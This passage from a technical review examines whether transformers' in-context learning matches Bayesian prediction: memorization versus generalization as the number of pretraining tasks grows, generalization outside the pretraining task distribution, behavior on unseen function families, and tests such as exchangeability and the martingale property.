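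On longer lists, the model kept approaching ridge regression until training ended, well after this rule predicted it would turn away. Above the threshold, its learning curves closely resembled those of a model that saw new tasks in every sequence. Raventós and colleagues conclude that insufficient training is not the whole explanation, but they caution that their runs were finite and their learning rate declined over time.

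Wurgaft and colleagues say that they refute the claim of permanence. In their regression experiments with 256 and 512 tasks, the relative distance kept rising towards the memorizing predictor throughout 100,000 steps, even though the models still generalized well. But the distance to the generalizing predictor was shrinking too. The relative distance is

½ · [ 1 + (distance to generalizing − distance to memorizing) / (distance between the two) ]

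Suppose the two predictors are 0.40 apart. A model that starts 0.30 from the generalizing predictor and 0.50 from the memorizing one has a relative distance of 0.25. If these distances fall to 0.20 and 0.35, the relative distance rises to 0.31, even though the model has moved closer to both predictors.

So the measurements don't contradict each other. Raventós and colleagues reported the absolute distance to ridge regression, which fell in both experiments. The two groups disagree about how the curves would continue. Wurgaft and colleagues expect the distance to start rising eventually, as it did with 64 tasks, but acknowledge that this may take a very long time. Their regression runs also used only 12.8 million sequences, compared with about a billion in the longest runs of Raventós and colleagues.

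Their best evidence for late memorization comes from the balls-and-urns task. They trained one model on 256 urns for 2 million steps and another on 512 urns for 10 million, with a declining learning rate. Crossover times grew more than proportionally with the number of urns, and the last two crossovers came even later than the formula predicted. With a constant learning rate, some models plateaued before they reached the memorizing predictor, which the formula doesn't allow for. In regression, a declining learning rate removed this plateau with 500 warm-up steps but not with 5,000.

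The faster-than-proportional growth is compatible with the exponent of 0.47 because the two results concern different events. Raventós and colleagues timed when the model came closest to ridge regression, while Wurgaft and colleagues timed when it was equally close to both predictors.

The estimate of 7,000 chains supports the view that the model keeps the general rule permanently, but only for a network of fixed size. The formula of Wurgaft and colleagues assumes that the network can represent the memorizing predictor, so it doesn't apply when the network can't. Both can be right if large enough networks always memorize eventually and networks that are too small never do.

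Capacity is a less obvious explanation for the models of Carroll and colleagues, which stopped memorizing when the number of training tasks reached around 256. Those tasks amount to only 2,048 numbers, and the network has 2.65 million parameters. But the network has to compare the context with every task as well as store the numbers. Carroll and colleagues don't rule out a capacity limit, and they also consider insufficient training, a declining ability to learn as training goes on, and a basic difference between gradient descent and Bayesian inference. The models trained on close to 256 tasks came closest to ridge regression well before the end of their runs, which is evidence against insufficient training.

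### What would settle the dispute

Longer training alone can't prove that memorization never happens, but it could test the predicted times. The curve from Gibson and colleagues implies that, in their setup, memorization takes about three times as long with 5,000 chains as with 3,500, and never happens with 10,000. A crossover with 10,000 chains in the same network would refute their estimate. Researchers should keep the learning rate high enough for the network to keep changing, and check whether its loss on the pretraining tasks falls below the generalizing predictor's. A lower loss requires information about the particular list of pretraining tasks, so it is a clearer sign of memorization than relative distance.

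Researchers could test the capacity explanation by keeping the number of chains at 10,000 and enlarging the layers that decode the chain's identity. If capacity is the obstacle, the larger network should eventually memorize. Gibson and colleagues varied these layers only in the simplified network, which has no competing general method.

Another experiment could steer the network toward the memorizing solution by giving it each task's identity during training, then gradually withdrawing this information. If the network still had a lower loss than the generalizing predictor without the identities, it would be able to represent the memorizing solution, and the training process would be what prevents it from memorizing in ordinary training. If it went back to generalizing, the result would be ambiguous, because the network might be unable to represent the memorizing solution without the identities,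 or the solution might be unstable under further training.

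## What if the pretraining tasks cover only part of the task space?

A transformer can solve tasks from a region that pretraining never sampled, sometimes much better than exact Bayesian prediction would. In linear regression, transformers have done this when the pretraining tasks varied widely in every direction and the test data was similar in scale to the pretraining data. They have failed on tasks in directions missing from pretraining, and on inputs or labels much larger than those in pretraining.

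Unlike in the last two sections, the new tasks here come from outside the pretraining distribution, but they are still the same kind of function as the pretraining tasks.

### Training on a cap of a sphere

Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, trained transformers on linear functions of ten inputs, using only weight vectors of length 1, which form the surface of a sphere. They drew the pretraining tasks from a cap of this sphere, made up of all vectors within an angle φ of a fixed pole. The cap covers half the sphere at φ = 90° and all of it at φ = 180°.

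They trained 12 models, with φ from 15° to 180° in steps of 15°. Each training sequence had a new task from the cap and 50 normally distributed inputs. They tested the models on tasks from bands 5° wide, out to the opposite pole.

Without label noise, the behavior changed at a cap size of about 120°. Models trained on smaller caps were accurate on new tasks inside the cap and inaccurate outside it, while models trained on larger caps had low error in every band. With noise of variance 0.25, the behavior changed at about 135°. A second run with new seeds gave consistent results, but both thresholds are imprecise because of the 15° steps.

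A 120° cap covers 94% of a ten-dimensional sphere, but the center of the uncovered region, the opposite pole, is still 60° from the nearest pretraining task. With these inputs, the mean squared error is the squared distance between the estimated and true weight vectors, which for unit vectors 60° apart is 2 − 2 cos 60° = 1. A model that could only choose tasks from the cap would therefore do no better at the opposite pole than one that ignored the context and always predicted zero, which also has an error of 1.

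The threshold stayed near 120° when Goddard and colleagues changed the number of inputs. In three dimensions, a 120° cap covers only 75% of the sphere, so the share covered can't determine the threshold. Models with two, three and ten layers also had the same threshold. Goddard and colleagues leave a theory of the transition to future work.

### What an exact Bayesian would do

With label noise, an exact Bayesian whose prior covers only the cap converges to the task in the cap nearest the true one. If the cap extends 135° from the pole and the true task is 175° from the pole, the nearest task in the cap is 40° away, which leaves an error of about 0.47 above the noise no matter how many examples there are. Least squares would have an error of about 0.07 above the noise after 49 examples, and this would keep shrinking with more examples.

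Goddard and colleagues write that the Bayesian estimate must lie in the cap, and use the nearest task in the cap as their reference. This isn't quite right, because an average of vectors on a sphere lies inside the sphere. In the example, the best possible average has an error of about 0.08. A Bayesian whose posterior is still spread out could therefore do better than the reference.

For small caps, the reference is also easy to beat. With a 45° cap, the nearest task has an error of 3.3 in the band at 175°, while always predicting zero has an error of 1. Goddard and colleagues use this standard when they point out that models trained on caps of 45° or more already generalize to some extent.

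Without noise, ten examples determine the function exactly. If that function is outside the cap, no task in the cap fits them all, so the posterior is undefined. With fewer than ten examples, some task in the cap may still fit.

The training loss offers a partial explanation for the transition. Least squares recovers any noiseless task from ten examples, so knowing the cap helps mainly in shorter contexts, where it helps a lot if the cap is small. Models trained on caps of up to about 90° beat least squares on short contexts from their own cap, and the model trained on a 15° cap did worse than least squares on long contexts. Above 120°, the models performed much like least squares, although their error never quite reached zero. The benefit of specializing therefore nearly disappears when the cap is large, but this doesn't explain why the change comes at 120°.

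### Combining a cap with a limited number of tasks

Goddard and colleagues also trained 480 models on finite lists of tasks from a cap. They combined the 12 angles with ten list lengths, from 4 to 2,048 tasks, and trained four models for each combination. The results fell into three regions:

- With too few tasks, the models did badly on new tasks both inside and outside the cap.
- With enough tasks from a small cap, they solved new tasks inside it but not outside.
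- With enough tasks from a large cap, they solved new tasks everywhere.

The boundary for success outside the cap ran diagonally across the diagram, so the required angle and number of tasks depend on each other. The exact boundaries depend on how the errors are scaled and on a cutoff of 0.01. Outside the cap, Goddard and colleagues divided the error by 4, the largest possible value for two unit vectors, so "solved" means an error below 0.04 before scaling.

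Raventós and colleagues put the threshold at 16,000 or more tasks, many more than these lists contain. They based it on the effect of additional training rather than on final accuracy.

### Shorter vectors and other problems

After training only on weight vectors of length 1, models with caps of about 45° or more were also accurate on shorter vectors from the same range of directions.

A similar transition appeared at about 135° in classification, where the label depends on whether w·x is positive. For a small nonlinear network with three inputs and 12 parameters, the threshold depended on how the parameters were sampled. It was again about 135° when the two layers' parameters came from separate spheres, but about 60° when all 12 came from one sphere.

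The 60° threshold is harder to interpret because the angle between parameter vectors is a poor measure of how different two tasks are here. Near both poles of that sphere, the second layer's weights are small, so functions at opposite poles can resemble each other more than they resemble functions in between. Goddard and colleagues based the threshold on test angles below 90°. The next section covers changes to an entirely different kind of function.

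### Directions missing from pretraining

Every cap, however small, includes some variation in all ten directions. Hill, Eyre and Creager (2025), in *Transformers Don't In-Context Learn Least Squares Regression*, removed some directions completely. Using 20-dimensional inputs and no noise, they drew the pretraining task vectors from a random 10-dimensional subspace, then tested the transformer on vectors from the orthogonal subspace. With 40 examples, least squares solves these tasks exactly, but the transformer failed.

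Restricting the inputs instead of the tasks gave nearly the same result, although the two cases differ in Bayesian terms. If the tasks are restricted, the prior rules out noiseless data from an orthogonal task. If only the inputs are restricted, the prior still contains the true task and the usual formula still gives the right answer, so the failure comes from the network.

Kwon, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of In-Context Learning*, worked out what happens in linear attention, the simplified transformer from the section on the number of tasks. With long contexts, the best such model predicts

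ŷ = x · Pw

where P projects the true task vector w onto the *span* of the pretraining tasks, i.e. the set of all vectors that can be built by adding and scaling them. The model recovers the part of the task inside the span and discards the rest.

If pretraining covers a single subspace with r dimensions, and the test subspace is tilted from it by an angle θ, the expected error is r sin²θ plus the noise variance. If pretraining instead draws each task from one of two orthogonal subspaces, the model solves tasks that combine the two, even though they have probability zero in pretraining, because they lie in the span of the two subspaces.

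GPT-2-style transformers showed both patterns in experiments with 20 inputs and 5-dimensional subspaces. Similarly, a transformer trained on three cosine waves, one at a time, could predict sums of them, but one trained on a single wave could not.

The transformer's success on combined tasks also departs from exact Bayesian prediction. With some label noise, a Bayesian predictor whose prior contains only the two subspaces would settle on the one closer to the task. For tasks tilted 30° from one subspace towards the other, its error would be 5 sin² 30° = 1.25.

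The failures outside the span also differ from the Bayesian answer. Kwon and colleagues gave the pretraining tasks a variance of 0.00001 in every direction, so strictly speaking, the prior excluded no task. Exact Bayesian inference would have recovered any task from 20 noiseless examples.

Linear attention shows why such a small variance doesn't help. With independent standard normal inputs, the best model multiplies its raw estimate along each direction by

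λ / [ (1 + 1/n) λ + (T + σ²)/n ]

where λ is the variance of the pretraining tasks along that direction, T is the sum of these variances over all directions, σ² is the noise variance and n is the number of examples. A factor near 1 means that the model uses the direction fully. With two 5-dimensional subspaces, 150 examples and no noise, the factor is 0.93 for directions within the subspaces. For a direction with variance 0.00001 it is 0.0003, so the model ignores it almost completely. Longer contexts raise the factor, but with this variance it would take about half a million examples to reach one half.

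Between these extremes, some directions are present in pretraining but rare. *Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning* shows that if test tasks lie mostly in such directions, adding more distinct pretraining tasks can increase the error of linear attention. The paper's measure of the mismatch between pretraining and test tasks also predicted the errors of nonlinear transformers.

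### Does similarity between tasks explain the difference?

Goddard and colleagues suggest that Hill and colleagues' transformer failed because the natural measure of similarity between linear tasks is their inner product, which is zero for orthogonal tasks. Hill and colleagues instead emphasize that their test tasks lie outside the span of the pretraining data.

The two explanations make different predictions for the subspace experiments. A follow-up paper, *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning* (Kwon, Xu and colleagues, 2026), tested tasks tilted out of a 10-dimensional span. A task tilted by 30° is very similar to its nearest counterpart in pretraining, with a cosine of 0.87. Yet the predicted error is 10 sin² 30° = 2.5, a quarter of the error from always predicting zero, and longer contexts don't reduce it. GPT-2-style models again matched the theory.

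A model can also succeed on a task that has low similarity to every pretraining task. Suppose pretraining uses 100 orthogonal subspaces, one at a time, and the test task combines all of them equally. Its cosine with any pretraining task is at most 0.1, but linear attention still solves it if the context is long enough. For orthogonal subspaces, whether a task lies in the span of the pretraining tasks explains success better than its similarity to individual tasks.

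The span of the training tasks can't explain the threshold at 120°, because a 15° cap already spans all ten dimensions and models trained on it still failed outside it. The cap experiments therefore contradict Kwon and colleagues' suggestion that transformers generalize beyond their training distribution when test tasks lie in the span of the training tasks.

Their form of linear attention also can't reproduce the failure at the opposite pole. Its output is proportional to the context labels, so flipping the sign of every label flips the sign of the prediction. If the model is accurate near one pole, it is equally accurate near the other. The specialized transformers must have learned something this model leaves out, presumably that the tasks in a small cap all point in roughly the same direction. The subspace experiments don't test this, because their task distributions are symmetric around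 zero.

Generalizing beyond the pretraining tasks seems to require at least two things. The pretraining tasks must vary enough in every direction that the test tasks use, and they must not be so concentrated on one side that the model does better by specializing. No experiment here varied the two separately. An experiment could do this by pretraining on two small caps at opposite poles, which would remove the preference for one side but keep the variation in the other directions small.

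### Larger inputs and labels

Ahuja and Lopez-Paz (2023), in *A Closer Look at In-Context Learning under Distribution Shifts*, trained transformers on ten standard normal inputs, then raised the mean of every input from 0 to 2 or 4. The models did moderately worse at a mean of 2 and failed at 4.

Goddard and colleagues suggest that the pretraining inputs weren't diverse enough. To test this, they drew the inputs from a cap and the tasks from the whole sphere. They found a transition at about 105°, which was noisier than the transition for tasks.

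The cap test shows that the range of input directions can matter, but it doesn't explain the earlier failure, because Ahuja and Lopez-Paz's pretraining inputs already covered every direction. In their test, raising each mean to 4 makes a typical input vector about four times as long and increases the labels by the same factor, whereas all inputs in the cap test had length 1.

Scale would also explain why Garg and colleagues found their transformer fairly robust. In most of their tests, they rescaled the shifted inputs to the same average squared length as in pretraining. When they scaled up the query, the error rose little up to a factor of 2 and slowly beyond that.

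With linear attention, if all inputs double while the task stays the same, the labels double too, and the average of y·x over the context becomes four times as large. The learned correction stays fixed, so the model's estimate of the task is four times too large.

A full transformer could in principle adjust to the new scale, but Naim, Bolte and Asher (2025), in *Why Transformers Struggle with Distribution-Independent In-Context Learning*, found that theirs didn't. They trained 12-layer transformers on noiseless polynomials with inputs and coefficients between −1 and 1, then tested them on polynomials with a wider range of coefficients. Least squares remained exact. The table shows the transformer's mean squared error on straight lines.

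| Coefficients between | Standard transformer | Share of the error from always predicting zero | Retrained without final normalization |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 and 1 | 0.000009 | 0.002% | 0.000004 |
| −2 and 2 | 0.04 | 2% | 0.025 |
| −3 and 3 | 0.62 | 16% | 0.63 |
| −5 and 5 | 4.29 | 39% | 5.11 |
| −10 and 10 | 27.06 | 61% | 35.98 |

Models can fail on these tasks when the coefficients are too large, even though the tasks are in the span of the pretraining tasks and have the same form. Goddard and colleagues' models handled shorter vectors easily, perhaps because these produce small labels, which are common in pretraining. Longer vectors produce labels that were rare or absent in pretraining.

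Part of the cause is that a standard transformer rescales its internal representation to a fixed size just before the output, which caps how large a prediction can be. But removing this step and retraining didn't solve the problem, as the last column shows.

Naim and colleagues also found that attention narrowed when the query moved outside the training range. At nine times the original range, the first layer attended to the equivalent of fewer than two positions. But models trained with flatter attention failed in the same way, so narrower attention can't be the whole explanation either.

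More varied pretraining data can help. Hill and colleagues trained a transformer on inputs at three scales, and its error grew much less as the test inputs got larger. *Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context* (2023) reports that linear attention still failed on shifted inputs after training on varied input distributions, while larger nonlinear transformers did better, especially with such training. When Naim and colleagues widened the training range, the size of the errors changed, but the model still failed on test data far enough outside the new range.

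## What does the model do with a kind of function it never saw?

A transformer usually handles a new kind of function as if it belonged to one of the kinds from pretraining. This works well if one of those kinds fits the data closely. Results are mixed for combinations of familiar kinds, such as a line plus a wave. Including even one combination in pretraining can make a large difference.

A *family* is a set of functions of the same form, such as all lines or all sine waves. Changing a line's slope gives another function in the same family, while adding a sine wave to the line gives a function from a new family.

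### Lines, waves and their sums

In *Pretraining Data Mixtures Enable Narrow Model Selection Capabilities in Transformer Models*, Yadlowsky, Doshi and Tripuraneni (2023) began by testing how well a transformer chooses between two families of functions it saw in pretraining. They trained one model on an even mixture of dense linear functions, in which all 20 coefficients are nonzero, and sparse ones, in which only two are. After 16 examples, it was about as accurate on each family as a model trained on that family alone.

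Exact Bayesian prediction would also do this, because each example shifts the posterior towards the family that explains it better. *In-Context Learning through the Bayesian Prism* (2023) compared a transformer with exact Bayesian prediction using two families of linear functions, one with a first coefficient that is always 3 and one with −3. At every context length, the coefficients implied by the transformer's predictions were almost identical to the exact posterior mean.

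Yadlowsky and colleagues then moved to functions of one input. Their mixture contained lines through the origin and cosine waves of random height and frequency. The model predicted new lines and waves well. It predicted weighted sums of a line and a wave reasonably well when one dominated, but erratically when both contributed substantially.

The model also failed on functions from a family it had seen in pretraining when their frequencies were extreme, though it coped with fairly rare ones. The average frequency in pretraining was 1, and frequencies above 5 or below 0.01 had a probability of less than one in ten million. Yadlowsky and colleagues concluded that what a transformer can learn in context depends mostly on what its pretraining data cover.

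These failures don't show a departure from Bayes' rule. The main experiments had no label noise, so a few examples from a sum are enough to rule out every line and every wave in the prior, which leaves the PPD undefined. Yadlowsky and colleagues mention similar results with label noise, where a PPD does exist, but they didn't compare the model's predictions with it.

### A sine with a slope

Müller and colleagues replied in 2024 that a model can still predict sloped waves when its prior contains none. They trained a PFN on an even mixture of lines and flat sine waves, with inputs between 0 and 1. All the waves had the same frequency and a height of 0.2, and the noise had a standard deviation of 0.1. Given data from a slightly sloped sine, both the PFN and the exact PPD predicted a sloped sine.

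An example shows why. Suppose the true curve is

y = 0.4(x − 0.5) − 0.2 sin(3πx)

The prior contains the flat wave −0.2 sin(3πx) and a close approximation of the line that best fits the true curve. If the posterior gives them equal weight, their average is a sloped wave with half the true slope and half the true height, so the PPD has the right kind of shape but is too flat.

The exact prediction keeps this shape only while both the wave and the line remain plausible. In the example, the wave has a mean squared error of 0.0133 and the line has one of 0.0182. With noise of variance 0.01, ten typical examples favor the wave by about 11 to 1, and fifty favor it by about 190,000 to 1. The slope then disappears from the prediction.

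The network in Müller and colleagues' own test kept predicting a sloped sine even when more data made the exact prediction worse. As the slope increased, the eight best networks from their search all predicted a higher wave than the exact PPD did, an error that Müller and colleagues attribute to the architecture. In the example above, though, a higher wave would be closer to the true curve.

The two papers conflict less than Müller and colleagues suggest. When the slope is slight, the wave dominates, and Yadlowsky and colleagues' model did reasonably well then too. Müller and colleagues also used waves only twice as high as the noise's standard deviation, so a line and a wave could both stay plausible for several examples, which can't happen in noiseless data.

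### Fitting a function from the wrong family

In *Can In-Context Learning Really Generalize to Out-of-Distribution Tasks?*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024) pretrained three transformers, each on a single family of functions: linear functions of 20 inputs, linear functions of the squared inputs, or small ReLU networks, a simple type of neural network. They then tested each model on the other two families.

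As the context grew, each transformer's error approached that of a function from its pretraining family fitted to the same examples by gradient descent. For instance, the transformer trained on linear functions became about as accurate as a fitted linear function.

On unfamiliar families, the error of the linear and quadratic models also peaked at exactly 20 examples. A linear function of 20 inputs can pass through 20 points exactly, but if the true rule isn't linear, this often takes extreme coefficients that predict new points badly. More examples then improve the fit. This peak is typical of least squares, so it is good evidence that these transformers compute something close to a least-squares fit.

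Strictly speaking, the training prior doesn't define a prediction here either, because the pretraining data had no noise and no linear function exactly fits more than 20 examples from a ReLU network. But if the prior included a tiny amount of label noise, the mean of its posterior predictive distribution would be close to the least-squares prediction. The transformers therefore behaved much like a Bayesian with a slightly noisier version of their prior.

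The best fit from the wrong family of functions can be useless. For example, Wang and colleagues drew inputs from a distribution symmetric around zero, which makes the squared inputs uncorrelated with the inputs, so the best linear prediction of any of their quadratic functions is zero.

Training on more tasks from the same family didn't help. Wang and colleagues trained models on up to a million different linear functions, far beyond the threshold Raventós and colleagues reported, and saw no improvement on quadratic functions or ReLU networks.

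A transformer trained on all three families was also tested on four new ones: square roots, cubes, sums of a linear and a quadratic function, and networks with a smoother activation function. On each, it was about as accurate as the best of the three single-family models, which was always the one trained on ReLU networks. The sums are the most informative case because the transformer had seen both linear and quadratic functions in pretraining, yet it did about as well as the model that had seen only ReLU networks.

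### What decides between families

In this pattern, which Wang and colleagues call a *low-test-error preference*, the model favors the pretraining functions with the lowest error on the context. ReLU networks are the most flexible of the three families, so the experiment with four new families can't separate a preference for low error from a preference for flexibility. Wang and colleagues also prove a theorem about the low-test-error preference.

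The theorem covers a prior with several groups of linear tasks. Each group has a typical weight vector, around which its tasks vary with variance σ_w², and a typical input mean. If groups a and b start with probabilities π_a and π_b, the ideal predictor changes the odds of a against b to

(π_a / π_b) · exp(Ψ_μ + Ψ_w)

where Ψ_μ depends on the inputs in the context and the query, and Ψ_w on how well each group explains the labels. According to the theorem, if a's typical vector has a lower squared error on the context than b's, then Ψ_w is at least zero.

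Wang and colleagues describe their assumptions as mild, but one of them is impossible to satisfy with more than one input. It requires the matrix x xᵀ of each example to have no eigenvalue below 1, and with two or more inputs this matrix always has an eigenvalue of zero. Fortunately, the result doesn't need this assumption. Another one requires the average of x xᵀ over the context to be the identity matrix, meaning that the inputs are uncorrelated and each has a mean square of 1. From this alone, a direct calculation gives

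Ψ_w = (R_b − R_a) / [ 2(σ_w² + σ_y²/T) ]

where R_a and R_b are the mean squared errors of the two typical vectors, σ_y² is the variance of the label noise and T is the number of examples.

The formula also limits the preference. If R_a is lower than R_b by 0.5 and σ_w² is 0.25, the labels multiply the odds by at most e, or about 2.7, however long the context is. If each group were a single function, the odds would grow exponentially with context length. They stay bounded because each group gives some probability to every linear function, so both groups can adapt to the data.

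The inputs can also decide the outcome, because Ψ_μ favors the group whose typical inputs are closer to those in the context, and it can outweigh the labels. Kobialka and colleagues describe the same danger for PFNs whose prior links features and labels.

The theorem is about the ideal predictor. Wang and colleagues checked it by applying the exact formula, rather than a trained transformer, to data from a ReLU network. The evidence that transformers share this preference comes from the separate tests on new families of functions.

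### New labels for a familiar rule

Large language models can sort sentences into classes with meaningless names such as "foo" and "bar", which can look like learning a new task. Wang and colleagues built a small version of this setup. A linear function gives each input a score, and the rounded score determines its class. A number s, fixed within each context, determines which entries of a large table serve as the class labels.

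They trained three models, with s between 100 and 200, 100 and 1,000, or 100 and 2,000. Only the model with the widest range was accurate on labels that none of the models had seen, with s between 3,000 and 3,100. With about 50 examples, the context almost always contained the correct label, so the model could find an example with the same rounded score and copy its label.

Wang and colleagues then replaced the linear score with a quadratic one, and all three models failed, even when the correct label was in the context. The model can handle new labels, but only if it can use a familiar rule to tell which examples belong together.

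### An error that theory predicts in advance

*Learning Source Structure* (Feder and Urbanke, 2026) compares transformers with the exact Bayesian answer on a different type of data. Each token stands for a pair of symbols, and each symbol has eight options, so there are 64 possible tokens. In pretraining, the two symbols follow separate random processes, and each depends only on its own previous value.

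For the test, Feder and Urbanke shuffled which token stands for which pair. Read with the original table, the two symbols now depend on each other, which never happens under the prior. The PPD still exists, because sources in the prior can produce any sequence of tokens. With enough data, it settles on the best description that uses two separate processes, and its excess loss approaches

H(U′ | U) + H(V′ | V) − H(U′, V′ | U, V)

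where U and V are the current symbols, U′ and V′ are the next ones, and H is entropy. This is the information about the next token that two separate processes can't use.

For one set of sources, the formula gives 2.237 bits per token. After 1,024 tokens, the exact predictor had an excess loss of 2.299 bits, and the three transformers had 2.300, 2.305 and 2.309. Guessing uniformly among the 64 tokens would have given an excess loss of 2.89 bits, so the long context helped very little. The transformers matched the exact predictor less closely at shorter contexts. After 32 tokens, the two-layer transformer's loss was 0.21 bits higher than the exact predictor's, and the four-layer transformers' loss was 0.06 bits higher.

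In a test with coins, the transformer also deviated from the exact prediction, but it predicted better. Pretraining contained only coins that land heads with probability 0.2 or 0.8, while the test coin had a probability of 0.4. The exact prediction settles on 0.2, for an excess loss of 0.151 bits per flip. The transformer had a persistent error too, but its loss was up to 0.039 bits lower. In another test, the probability of heads switched from 0.2 to 0.8 after 128 flips, and the transformer's advantage reached 0.174 bits. By the time of the switch, the exact posterior put so much weight on 0.2 that it took many flips to change.

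### When the data become too improbable

If every pretraining function fits the data badly enough, a network may stop using those functions altogether. In Müller and colleagues' earlier experiment with step functions, the PFN fell back on something like nearest-neighbor prediction, which copies the label of the context example closest to the query.

The network's predictions diverged from the exact PPD well before the end of the support, probably because even a few badly fitting points can make a dataset too improbable to appear in pretraining. A larger network may not solve this, since Hülskamp and colleagues found that errors in rare settings partly persisted as they scaled up their models.

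A model can predict better by departing from the posterior. In the earlier example, the curve is 0.5 in the middle third of the input range and 0 elsewhere. The posterior favors a shallow step, which has a mean squared error of about 0.042. Copying the nearest label would have an error of about 0.01, the variance of the noise, except near the two jumps.

This fallback isn't universal. The linear model of Wang and colleagues was also tested on data that were impossible under its prior, but it made the same errors as a linear fit. One reason may be the number of inputs. Copying the nearest example's label works well with one input, because that example is usually close to the query, but it would work badly with 20 inputs, where even the nearest example is far away.

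### Training on a few combinations

Later studies tested whether a transformer can learn to combine families if pretraining includes some combinations. In *Understanding the Generalization of In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) used the waves sin x, cos x, sin 2x and cos 2x, each multiplied by a random number. They trained one model on these four families and sin 3x. They trained a second model on the same amount of data, but replaced sin 3x with sums of sin x and sin 2x.

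The table shows mean squared errors after 31 to 40 examples.

| Test function | Single waves only | One kind of sum added | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single waves (average of four) | 0.00002 | 0.00004 | 0.042 |
| sin x + cos x | 0.0017 | 0.0027 | 0.093 |
| sin x + cos 2x | 0.061 | 0.0002 | 0.095 |
| cos x + sin 2x | 0.047 | 0.0053 | 0.101 |
| Sum of all four | 0.184 | 0.0007 | 0.359 |

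Neither model had trained on any of the sums in the table. The model trained only on single waves did well on sin x + cos x, which is a shifted wave of the same frequency, but badly on most other sums. Adding one kind of sum to pretraining fixed most of these failures. The average error across all six unseen sums in the experiment fell from 0.051 to 0.0017.

Exact Bayesian prediction doesn't explain this improvement. Adding sums of sin x and sin 2x to the prior still leaves cos x + cos 2x outside it, and without noise the posterior predictive distribution (PPD) is undefined for data from that function. The second model must have learned something more general about adding waves.

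Products of waves were harder. The average error after 31 to 40 examples fell from 0.020 with no products in pretraining to 0.002 with four kinds of product, but this average includes kinds seen in pretraining, so it overstates the benefit for new ones. Zhang and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama-3, a large language model, on functions such as −|x| and x². The model failed to apply one function to the output of another unless the fine-tuning data included some examples of doing so. With a few such examples, it could also handle other compositions.

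The failure on sums of single waves conflicts with the earlier result of Kwon and colleagues, whose transformer learned three cosine waves separately and then predicted their sums. It isn't clear which difference between the two setups explains the conflict.

*In-Context Learning through the Bayesian Prism* found a similar benefit from training on more families. Ten inputs give 55 products of two inputs, counting squares. Each family is a choice of ten of these products, and its functions are weighted sums of those ten. There are about 29 billion possible families. Models trained on few families did badly on new ones, but models trained on enough families, up to 5,000 in the experiments, were as accurate on new families as on those from pretraining. Their accuracy approached that of Lasso, a regression method that favors few nonzero coefficients, applied to all 55 products.

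This also departs from the exact answer for the pretraining list, because a predictor that used the list would do better on the listed families. Part of the improvement may simply come from covering more products. Ten random families leave out about seven of the 55 products on average, while a hundred almost certainly include them all.

*Transformers as In-Context Samplers* (2026) tests a model that receives points from an unknown distribution and generates new ones. Given points along a mouth-shaped curve that was absent from training, the model generated new points along the same curve. This shows that the model uses the context, but it is weaker evidence that the model learned a new rule, because it could also land near the curve by generating points close to the given ones.

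### What holds across the studies

The most consistent result is that models use a family from pretraining when it fits the data reasonably well. This holds for waves, linear functions and sequences of tokens, and across different architectures. As a result, the error can stay large even with a long context, as in the tests by Wang and colleagues and by Feder and Urbanke.

There is also fairly good evidence that the variety of families matters more than the number of tasks within one family. Pretraining on a million linear functions didn't help with quadratic ones, while pretraining on a single kind of sum helped with many others. But the successes all involved new arrangements of parts already in pretraining, so they don't show that variety helps with an entirely new part.

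The exact posterior predicts the network's behavior less reliably once it becomes very confident in a wrong function. In the tests with the sloped sine and the switching coin, the network was less extreme than the posterior and more accurate. With the shuffled tokens, its error was almost exactly the same as the posterior's. None of these studies gives a rule for predicting whether the network will match the posterior or do better on a new problem.

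## Is behavior outside the prior still Bayesian in some sense?

Behavior outside the prior can still be Bayesian, although sometimes only for a different prior than the one used in pretraining. A transformer's predictions can differ from the Bayesian answer for its own set of pretraining tasks but match the Bayesian answer for a broader prior. Researchers can partly test whether predictions are Bayesian without knowing the prior, because Bayesian predictions must be consistent with each other in certain ways. Several language models failed such tests in 2024. Results for TabPFN are ambiguous, and the tests so far haven't targeted data outside the prior.

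### Three claims that share one word

The strictest claim is that a network computes the posterior predictive distribution (PPD) for its pretraining distribution. The main argument for it is that the pretraining loss rewards this. In 2024, Müller and colleagues defended the claim with cases where the exact posterior predicted surprising generalizations, such as smooth curves from a prior of step functions. In their sloped-sine test, more training also brought the network closer to the exact PPD, though with diminishing returns.

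The claim that prior-fitted transformers approximate Bayesian inference applies only to data that the prior can generate, though a network's built-in symmetries can extend this range. For example, if a network's architecture makes it respond to shifted inputs exactly as it does to the originals, its behavior on shifted data is predictable even if the prior never generates such data.

Raventós and colleagues rejected this strict claim when they described in-context learning as "non-Bayesian". They were responding to a theory that a model retrieves relevant pretraining tasks and predicts from them. The theory didn't fit their transformer, whose predictions departed from dMMSE as the list of pretraining tasks grew. In the text, they call the model non-Bayesian "with respect to the pretraining task distribution", but the paper's title omits this qualification.

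A weaker claim is that the network is Bayesian for some prior. A model that matches ridge regression is Bayesian in this sense, with a normal distribution over regression coefficients as its prior. Raventós and colleagues point out this connection, and Wurgaft and colleagues make it central to their reply. The two groups disagree more about whether to call the network Bayesian than about how it behaves. However, the match only covers data like those in the tests. With enough examples, ridge regression also works for unusually large coefficients, where transformers in similar experiments failed.

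Wurgaft and colleagues also make a broader claim that covers training as well as inference. On this view, learning ridge regression before dMMSE is rational for a learner that initially favors simple predictors. The best evidence is the close fit of their weighted-average formula. They conclude that researchers should ask under which assumptions in-context learning is Bayesian. This is reasonable, but with enough freedom to choose the assumptions, almost any learner would count as Bayesian. The claim therefore depends on how well the formula predicts new results, and they have tested it only on sequences from pretraining tasks.

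### Two conditions that don't mention the prior

Suppose a Bayesian believes that the examples are independent draws from one unknown task. Two conditions then hold for any prior.

The first is *exchangeability*. The probability of a whole sequence of examples doesn't depend on their order:

p(z₁, z₂, …, zₙ) = p(the same examples in any other order)

The second is the *martingale property*. If the predictor draws the next example from its own prediction and adds it to the context, its new prediction may differ, but on average it equals the old one:

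E[ new prediction | D ] = prediction given D

The reason is that a sample from the model's own beliefs carries no information about the world. *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (Falck, Wang and Holmes, 2024) describes a violation as the model creating knowledge out of nothing.

For example, two rules could predict a coin's next flip after h heads and t tails. The *counting rule* gives heads a probability of (h + 1)/(h + t + 2), which is the exact Bayesian answer under a uniform prior on the coin's bias. The *squared rule* gives (h + 1)² / [(h + 1)² + (t + 1)²], which is further from 1/2 whenever h and t differ.

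| | Counting rule | Squared rule |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of heads, heads, tails | 0.083 | 0.04 |
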